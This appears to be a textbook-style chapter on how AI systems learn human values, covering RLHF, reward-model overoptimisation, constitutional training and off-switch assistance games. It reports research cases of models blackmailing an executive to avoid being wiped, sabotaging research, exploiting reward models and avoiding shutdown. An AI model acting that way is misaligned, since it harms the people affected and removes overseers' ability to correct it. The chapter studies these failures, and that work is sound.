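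Averaging within each group also hides differences between its members. In both groups the standard deviation of sharing was larger than the average, so some people must have shared far more than others. An agent trained on the average may behave like almost no one in the group. Sorting people by how they behave, as in the method for finding groups with shared weights, would probably produce groups that mix ethnicities. The agent could then use ethnicity as at most a first guess about a new person, and correct it by watching what that person does.

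A machine that learns from a community can also learn the community's prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the machine sees and does, for example to prevent unlawful discrimination, but somebody then has to decide which of the community's habits to keep.

### Whose values, in which situations, from what evidence?

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied these choices directly. They built a dataset called Re3Culture with over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in questionnaires about their values, including one based on Schwartz's ten basic values. They also wrote principles for behaviour in particular areas of life and answered more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations. For each situation, they chose the values that mattered, ranked them and wrote a response. They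 did this both for their own views and for what they thought their community expected.

The data support the worry that averaging a culture's values hides differences among its members. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture (0.306) was nearly as large as the difference between cultures (0.354). A sample of young city-dwellers might therefore misrepresent their country almost as badly as a sample of foreigners would. People's own values also differed from those they attributed to their community, so a designer has to decide which the machine should follow.

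Language models were poor substitutes for human participants. When asked to answer as members of a culture, they gave less varied answers than real people. Their answers were generally closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people themselves valued, and closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older people.

The situation mattered at least as much. Yao and colleagues used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also reversed between topics. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but self-direction outweighed conformity in personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115). One fixed set of weights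 per person can't represent this reversal, though weights that depend on the context could.

The 53% figure probably understates how much the questionnaires can predict. A language model translated the values people named in each situation into Schwartz's categories, and any errors it made would push the result towards 50%. The researchers also chose situations in which several priorities were reasonable, where people's choices are hardest to predict. Still, a machine given only someone's questionnaire could predict little about what they would put first in a difficult case.

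Many systems learn from people's choices between two answers written by a language model, but these choices may often have little to do with values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for such choices in an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. People did not mention values steadily more often as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. People may not always state, or know, their real reasons, but a learner that treated every such choice as evidence of someone's values would mostly be picking up other preferences, such as for helpful or accurate answers.

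People can give the same answer but have different priorities. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore was concerned with whether information is accurate and can be checked, and the participant from China with social harm and public order. A machine that recorded only their answers would treat them as agreeing. But if a newspaper published a true report that was likely to cause unrest, the participant from China might object, while the participant from Singapore would have no obvious reason to.

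Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to rank their values, which avoids this confusion. A language model acting as judge found 95.3% of the written responses consistent with the values participants had ranked. When the researchers swapped each participant's top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%, so the order matters somewhat, but most responses were compatible with either order. Participants had also ranked their values just before writing, which would encourage them to be consistent. If people often find reasons for judgements they have already made, as Haidt argues, some of these rankings may justify participants' judgements rather than show what caused them. The rankings are still better evidence than an answer alone for predicting what someone would say about a related case, since they were most alike among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic.

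## Learning from comparisons, judgements and text

Most of the systems described so far learned from how people drive, cook or choose a route, but a language model learns mainly from text. Developers train it first on a huge amount of human writing, then on ratings of its answers, and often on written principles.

### What text leaves in a model

The first stage is *pretraining*. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the token that actually came next more probable, by minimising

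$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Training a model to predict text is behaviour cloning applied to writing. To predict how an advice column or a family quarrel continues, the model has to learn a lot about what people approve of and resent.

Pretraining teaches a model many ways of responding without settling which it should use. If a user asks what to tell a friend who has written a dull novel, the model can produce a savage review, a tactful letter or plain flattery, depending on how the request is worded, because human writing contains all three. Pretraining also misses whatever people do but don't write about.

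Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's Claude models learned how an AI is expected to behave partly from science fiction, and that they fall back on those expectations where later training gives no guidance. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Later training had apparently tied good conduct more strongly to a character called Claude than to the network as a whole.

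### From comparisons to a reward

The second stage uses ratings. People find it hard to give an answer a consistent score out of ten, but can usually say which of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If $r(A)$ is the score of answer $A$, the probability that a rater prefers it to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

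This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a sensitivity of 1, so a reply that raters prefer 73% of the time scores about 1 point higher than the other reply.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method into deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Their raters compared video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. Three processes ran side by side:

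1. The agent acted, and trained to maximise the reward that a second network predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and a person said which was better, or that they were equally good or impossible to compare.
3. The second network, the reward model, adjusted its predictions to make the recorded choices more probable, by minimising $-\sum \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$.

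They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. This assumption reduces how much a single slip distorts the scores. If a rater mistakenly picks the lower-scoring of two clips whose scores differ by 5, the mistake adds 2.9 to the quantity being minimised, rather than 5.0.

Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. Nobody could have demonstrated the backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it is hard to write a reward for it, but anyone can recognise a better attempt. The main advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that people can use them to teach behaviour they can't demonstrate.

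For language models, the clips become written answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the standard recipe, in which the reward model learns to score the answer a rater chose above the one they rejected. The language model then trains to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If training makes an answer ten times as probable as it was, producing that answer costs $2.3\lambda$. Averaged over the answers the model gives, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

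After this stage, the model favours some of its many voices over others. The ratings don't record the raters' reasons. A rater who picks the tactful reply about the novel may care about kindness or may have found that reply better written. Yao and colleagues found that when people explain such choices, they cite helpfulness far more often than values.

### One score for many people

A reward model usually gives each answer one score, although the ratings come from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score represents. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, an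 old voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating another one.

Suppose 60% of raters rank the frank reply about the novel first, the tactful one second and the flattering one last. The other 40% rank the tactful reply first, the flattering one second and the frank one last.

| Reply | Beats frank | Beats tactful | Beats flattering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
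| Tactful | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The tactful reply wins, although people prefer the frank one to it by 60 to 40. That may well be a good result, since nobody ranks the tactful reply last. But it depends on the flattering reply being among the options, because without it the frank reply would win. The developers probably didn't choose this voting rule or know they were using one.

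Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority who favour frankness claimed to prefer flattery to tact, the averages would become 0.6 for frankness, 0.4 for tact and 0.5 for flattery, and frankness would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But answers that include it lose 80% of their comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. They don't claim that the average is always the better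 guide, because it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public collection of comparisons in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's data didn't show which standard applied to each pair. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

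| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a spread of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the low end of its predicted range of scores penalises answers that do well by one of the two standards and badly by the other. Predicting the range didn't help on its own. When answers were ranked by the same model's average scores, the harmful one came out ahead 32.1% of the time.

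### Optimising a reward model too hard

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training against it favours any answer it scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Using human raters to measure the damage would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking how the large model scored them.

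The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*: generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. This produces a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the true reward (the large model's score) followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ how fast the small model's errors offset that improvement. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak comes from keeping the best of about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$. In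 their experiments, the penalty for drifting did not raise the peak and had about the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on the settings.

Random errors can't explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score were the true reward plus unrelated noise, both following bell curves with equal variance. Half of each apparent gain would then be real, and the true reward would keep rising. The errors must therefore get worse as optimisation continues, probably because the optimised answers no longer resemble those in the reward model's training data, which makes its scores for them less reliable.

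More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a selection problem. If the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ answers is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and, in their model, reveals nothing about any others, so no learning method can do better than picking the best of those. Allowing the model a KL divergence of at most $K$ sets a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly like

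$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model they trained, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak true reward, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. A curve in $\ln M$ fit almost as well as the one in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. They advise letting the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when they randomly reversed a third of the labels.

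Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of this with small models. It worked best when each new reward model learned from comparisons from all the rounds so far. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every approach they tried. Language models trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, get worse in a similar way when optimised too far, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

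All three sets of experiments treated one model's scores as ground truth. Real raters get tired and can be fooled by confident mistakes, and experiments with a simulated rater whose judgements never change can't measure how much harm that does.

### Do models already know what people value?

Yudkowsky argued that human values are too complex to write into a machine. One reply is that people have already described them in millions of books and web pages, and that models trained on text have absorbed the description. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *Utility Engineering* that many researchers came to believe something like this once language models showed a grasp of everyday norms, and that discussion of how to learn values faded as a result.

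Good evidence supports the reply. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading language models and 47 people answered a questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten basic values, and the models ranked the values much as the people did.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether what a model has learned from text makes values easier to learn. Suppose a household robot steals sweets and its owner objects. If the robot represents stealing sweets as similar to other harmful acts, it can avoid those too without trying each one first. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. Wynn and colleagues also obtained similarity scores from a range of language models.

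They then gave each model's scores to a simple learning program. The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with the average human rating as its reward, and used the similarities to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 with no further learning. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the program's choices were in both phases, and the fewer immoral actions it took.

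The result held for nine of the ten qualities that Wynn and colleagues examined, including honesty and fairness. For the tenth, how difficult an action is, human-like similarities made no significant difference to the unfamiliar actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing the action. Human-like similarities were also not the best when the reward was just the length of the description. The raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the actions all came from one category of moral problem.

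Text does seem to give models usable knowledge of what people care about. But knowing what people value is different from being moved by it, as Soares argued before modern language models existed. A con artist, for example, can understand honesty very well without being honest. In the experiment, the learning program chose well because the experimenters made human approval its reward.

### Preferences that nobody intended

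Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have values of their own. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, using a formula similar to Bradley–Terry. The utilities predicted choices better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

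Some of the preferences were alarming. By varying the numbers of people in the outcomes, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly. They conclude that value learning remains unsolved, because models can acquire values that aren't copied from their training text and don't match what their developers wanted.

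More recent tests cast doubt on whether these are values in any strong sense. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements step by step and checked whether the preferences moved consistently in one direction. They often didn't, and the models appeared much less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences could serve as motives by promising models highly preferred outcomes in return for good work. On every task and with every model, the work was no better than when they offered an outcome the model ranked low, or nothing at all. A model might not believe the offer, or might already be doing its best. Even so, a person who wanted the prize would probably try a little harder for it than for something they disliked.

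Stated principles have a similar problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 everyday scenarios. The models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote what they would say. Even after this reasoning, the dialogue often didn't match the stated values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue closed more of the gap than correcting the reasoning did. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, too, the values that models endorsed on the questionnaire matched only weakly with the ones their decisions reflected, and the same was true of the human participants.

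If forced choices don't predict conduct, GPT-4o's exchange rate for lives may have little effect on what it does, and human-like questionnaire answers aren't very reassuring either. What models do in use is better evidence. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, built a hierarchy of values from real conversations with a language model. Conversations are closer to conduct than questionnaires are, though a model gives up nothing by recommending honesty to a user.

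Mazeika and colleagues also showed that stated preferences are fairly easy to change. They trained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training did not make the model's open-ended answers follow its stated preferences more closely. It picked its own top-ranked option in 30.0% of those answers after training, compared with 36.6% before.

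### Training on written principles

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues tried to change how a model behaves. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to have the model wiped and that he is having an affair. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

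The experimenters first tried to fix the problem by training the AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations. This barely helped. They then generated the examples again with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The second set worked far better, even though the AI did the right thing in both.

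| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's examples, a user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they look quite unlike the test. Training on them still matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did best on a broader set of automated audits. Training on situations like the test improved the test score but not the audit results. The test then no longer reveals the problem, even though most of it remains.

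The quality of the examples depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each draft answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Because Claude did the rewriting, the new model learns the principles as an earlier model understood them. If the earlier model misread a passage, the mistake could enter the training data, and having a written constitution doesn't prevent this.

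Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the kind of text used in pretraining. They generated documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably and the narration explains why. None of the stories targeted the tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefits of documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise it.

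But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. So did Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. This is the difference between knowing a set of values and holding them, and it appeared in models trained specifically to hold them. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

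Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how well the methods carry over to larger models, and they don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. The advice examples worked on a handful of fictional temptations and a limited set of audits, mostly with mid-sized models. It is much harder to test whether they would work in situations that neither the trainers nor the auditors thought of, which are the situations where a model would have to rely on its values.

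## Learning by working with a person and asking

Developers who train a model on ratings or written principles do most of the teaching before anyone uses it. A machine that works alongside a person can keep learning what that person wants by observing their actions and asking questions. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled this as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*.

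The game adds a second player to an MDP. In each state $s$, the person takes an action $a^H$ and the robot takes an action $a^R$. The two actions together determine how likely each next state is, and both players receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value.

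The robot therefore tries to maximise the person's reward without knowing what that reward is. This differs from inferring a reward by ordinary IRL and then adopting it. A robot that watched its owner every morning might infer that coffee is rewarding and then try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the owner.

The shared reward gives the players a reason to teach and to ask, though neither is part of the definition. The person gets more of what they want if the robot understands $\theta$, so teaching the robot can be worth some effort. The robot can't earn much reward without knowing $\theta$, so it has a reason to watch, experiment and ask.

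### A demonstration meant to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot who make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that $\theta$ is below a half, so its average guess would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

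Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. A person who teaches well gives up a little reward to show the robot how close the other options come to the best one.

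In a second test, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot had to act alone. A person acting as an ordinary expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while one acting as a teacher also visited the other good area, which gave the robot more information about the whole map. Across 500 random reward functions, robots did better after the teaching demonstrations, even though they interpreted them using maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the person isn't teaching.

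A robot can learn more if it expects a lesson. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with toy blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack, and the person and the robot will each add one. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot gives it only a 25% chance. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the low shape would always do that, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, so an ordinary IRL robot raises its estimate to

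$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4.$$

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had put the first block on top, the robot would have assigned the tall shape a probability of 1. The person cannot prevent the mistake at this point, nor in any case where the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape.

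A robot that expects the person to be teaching it reasons one step further. A person who wanted the tall shape could just as easily have put a block on top, which would have made that obvious. The robot infers that a block at the side means the low shape, and builds it.

This works in a single step only if the person can signal every goal with a different action at no loss, and it assumes the person chooses almost perfectly. If someone wanted the tall shape but happened to start at the side, the robot would become sure of the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to such worries that a robot of this kind at least gives people more control over what it does. They tested it by calculation, with two goals and no human participants.

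### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a robot tidying a study finds a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if the owner wants them gone and −20 if the owner needs them. The robot can throw them out, leave them alone, or ask the owner whether to throw them out. Asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts the owner. If the robot asks, it throws the papers out only if the owner says yes.

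With even odds, throwing the papers out yields 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, leaving them yields 0, and asking yields 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the owner wanting the papers gone, throwing them out yields $30p - 20$ and asking yields $10p - 1$.

| Chance that the owner wants them gone | Act | Leave | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Leave |
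| 50% | −5 | 0 | 4 | Ask |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 7 | Ask |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | Act or ask |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 | Act |

The robot doesn't ask when its confidence is above 95%, or when it is below 10%, in which case it leaves the papers alone. An answer is useful only if it might change what the robot does. At 95%, asking prevents a loss of 20 one time in twenty, so the average loss it prevents equals the loss from interrupting the person. If interrupting caused no loss, the robot would prefer to ask unless it were already certain.

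### From asking to accepting correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same reasoning to a machine that a person may want to stop. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. By waiting, it in effect asks the person for permission without penalty, and the person can refuse by switching it off.

A machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. A rational person will press the switch only if the machine's plan is bad, and then stopping is better for both of them. A machine that treats its goal as certain has no such reason, because being switched off can only stop it from achieving the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational person, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly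 better if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

People also make mistakes. If the owner of the papers gives the wrong answer one time in ten, a free question has an expected value of $11p - 2$, and the robot again stops asking when $p$ reaches about 95%. If the owner answers at random, asking is never better than the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

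For a machine whose belief about the plan's value $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they calculated the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbf{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person lets the plan go ahead, and $\pi'$ is how steeply that chance rises with the plan's value. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgement. The second term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random.

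A machine can't propose anything useful unless it knows something about what people want, so designers can't make it as uncertain as possible. But removing all its uncertainty is dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a machine leaves its off switch working only if it is somewhat uncertain about what the person wants.

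Deference also depends on the person knowing what the machine knows. Suppose the robot has seen copies of the papers in a drawer, but the owner has forgotten about them and would say no. The robot would then serve the owner better by not asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved that a machine with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Letting the machine and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less. However, the owner can't tell whether the robot is right about the copies.

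### A machine that is wrongly certain

All these results assume that the machine's beliefs about the reward are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In Carey's game, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal odds, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, making the machine score the −50 as +54.

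The faulty machine prefers the plan in both cases, so no instruction changes what it does. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The most anyone can gain from a game is 2, so the person would do better not to play. The earlier theorems don't apply, because they require the machine to have the correct beliefs about $\theta$.

If the machine has a hard-wired rule to shut down on command, the person can order the safe alternative, shut down any machine that disobeys, and average 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the place where the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine switch itself off. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the switch brings any benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than the whole reward function,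 such as one small component that programmers have verified.

The *problem of fully updated deference* can arise without a programming error. An uncertain machine values a person's answer only as information. If the tidying robot could settle the matter by reading the owner's diary, with a penalty of 0.5, it would expect 4.5 from reading and 4 from asking. Once it thought it had learned all it could, it would learn nothing new from an order to stop. A machine that foresaw this might avoid the off switch now, finish learning, and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create such an incentive.

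This does little harm if the machine ends up with the right reward. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a machine that cannot, because it considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. People want none of these and try to switch it off, but the machine finds out their favourite colour and carries on.

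In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the essay, Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied that a machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. He argued that people would probably still do far better than they could unaided even if the designers had left out the true reward but included one that differed from it by 0.1%. He added that a method for finding values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them.

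Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he expects that any rule people currently know how to write would give a machine values far from human ones. He pointed out that a machine stops investigating when further evidence no longer seems worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. A perfect rule would make correction unnecessary, but it would not make the machine accept correction.

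The disagreement is largely about whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Skalse and Abate's results on misspecification suggest that this can happen if the machine is wrong about how people choose, even when it gave the true reward a fair starting probability. Yudkowsky expects that such an error would usually be disastrous, but those results don't show that.

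Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty alone. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a machine five goals in strict order of priority. The first two are deferring to people and keeping the off switch available, and the last is the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference. This is closer to Carey's verified component, though somebody still has to define deference correctly.

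### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games were tiny because solving one requires planning for every belief the machine might hold about $\theta$. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed, but researchers still worked with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

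In their game, an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game *Minecraft*. The player sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct change to a block earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1, whoever makes it. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, probably because an assistant that doesn't yet know the goal gets most blocks wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do:

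1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and estimate their rewards.
3. The assistant picks a move that did well in the search.
4. After a batch of games, the network trains on the real blueprints, the person's real moves and the moves the search favoured.

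Training an assistant takes far more games than people could play, so a program stood in for the person. Programs that simply maximised reward, including one close to Boltzmann rationality, built faster than people, predicted people's moves badly and produced the worst assistants. The best stand-ins combined search with imitation of five people recorded over 18 games.

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human assistant, and an assistant that had learned mainly by imitation. The order varied, and the participants didn't know which assistant they had. The first two columns of figures below come from tests with a simulated player, and the last comes from the participants.

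| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions the real participants needed. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the remaining misplaced ones itself.

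### From blueprints to open-ended values

The task is less like learning human values than the number of goals suggests. The network predicts the block at each position separately, and every block has its own score, so it never has to compare $10^{400}$ houses. A value such as friendship can't be checked in separate parts like this. The participants also had a complete picture of what they wanted, which didn't change while they built, whereas nobody has a complete picture of a good life.

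Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The moves would be chat messages, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would not be rewarded for fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge. But it would be learning to help a language model's imitation of a person, and it might learn to exploit the judge's errors, as models trained with reward models do.

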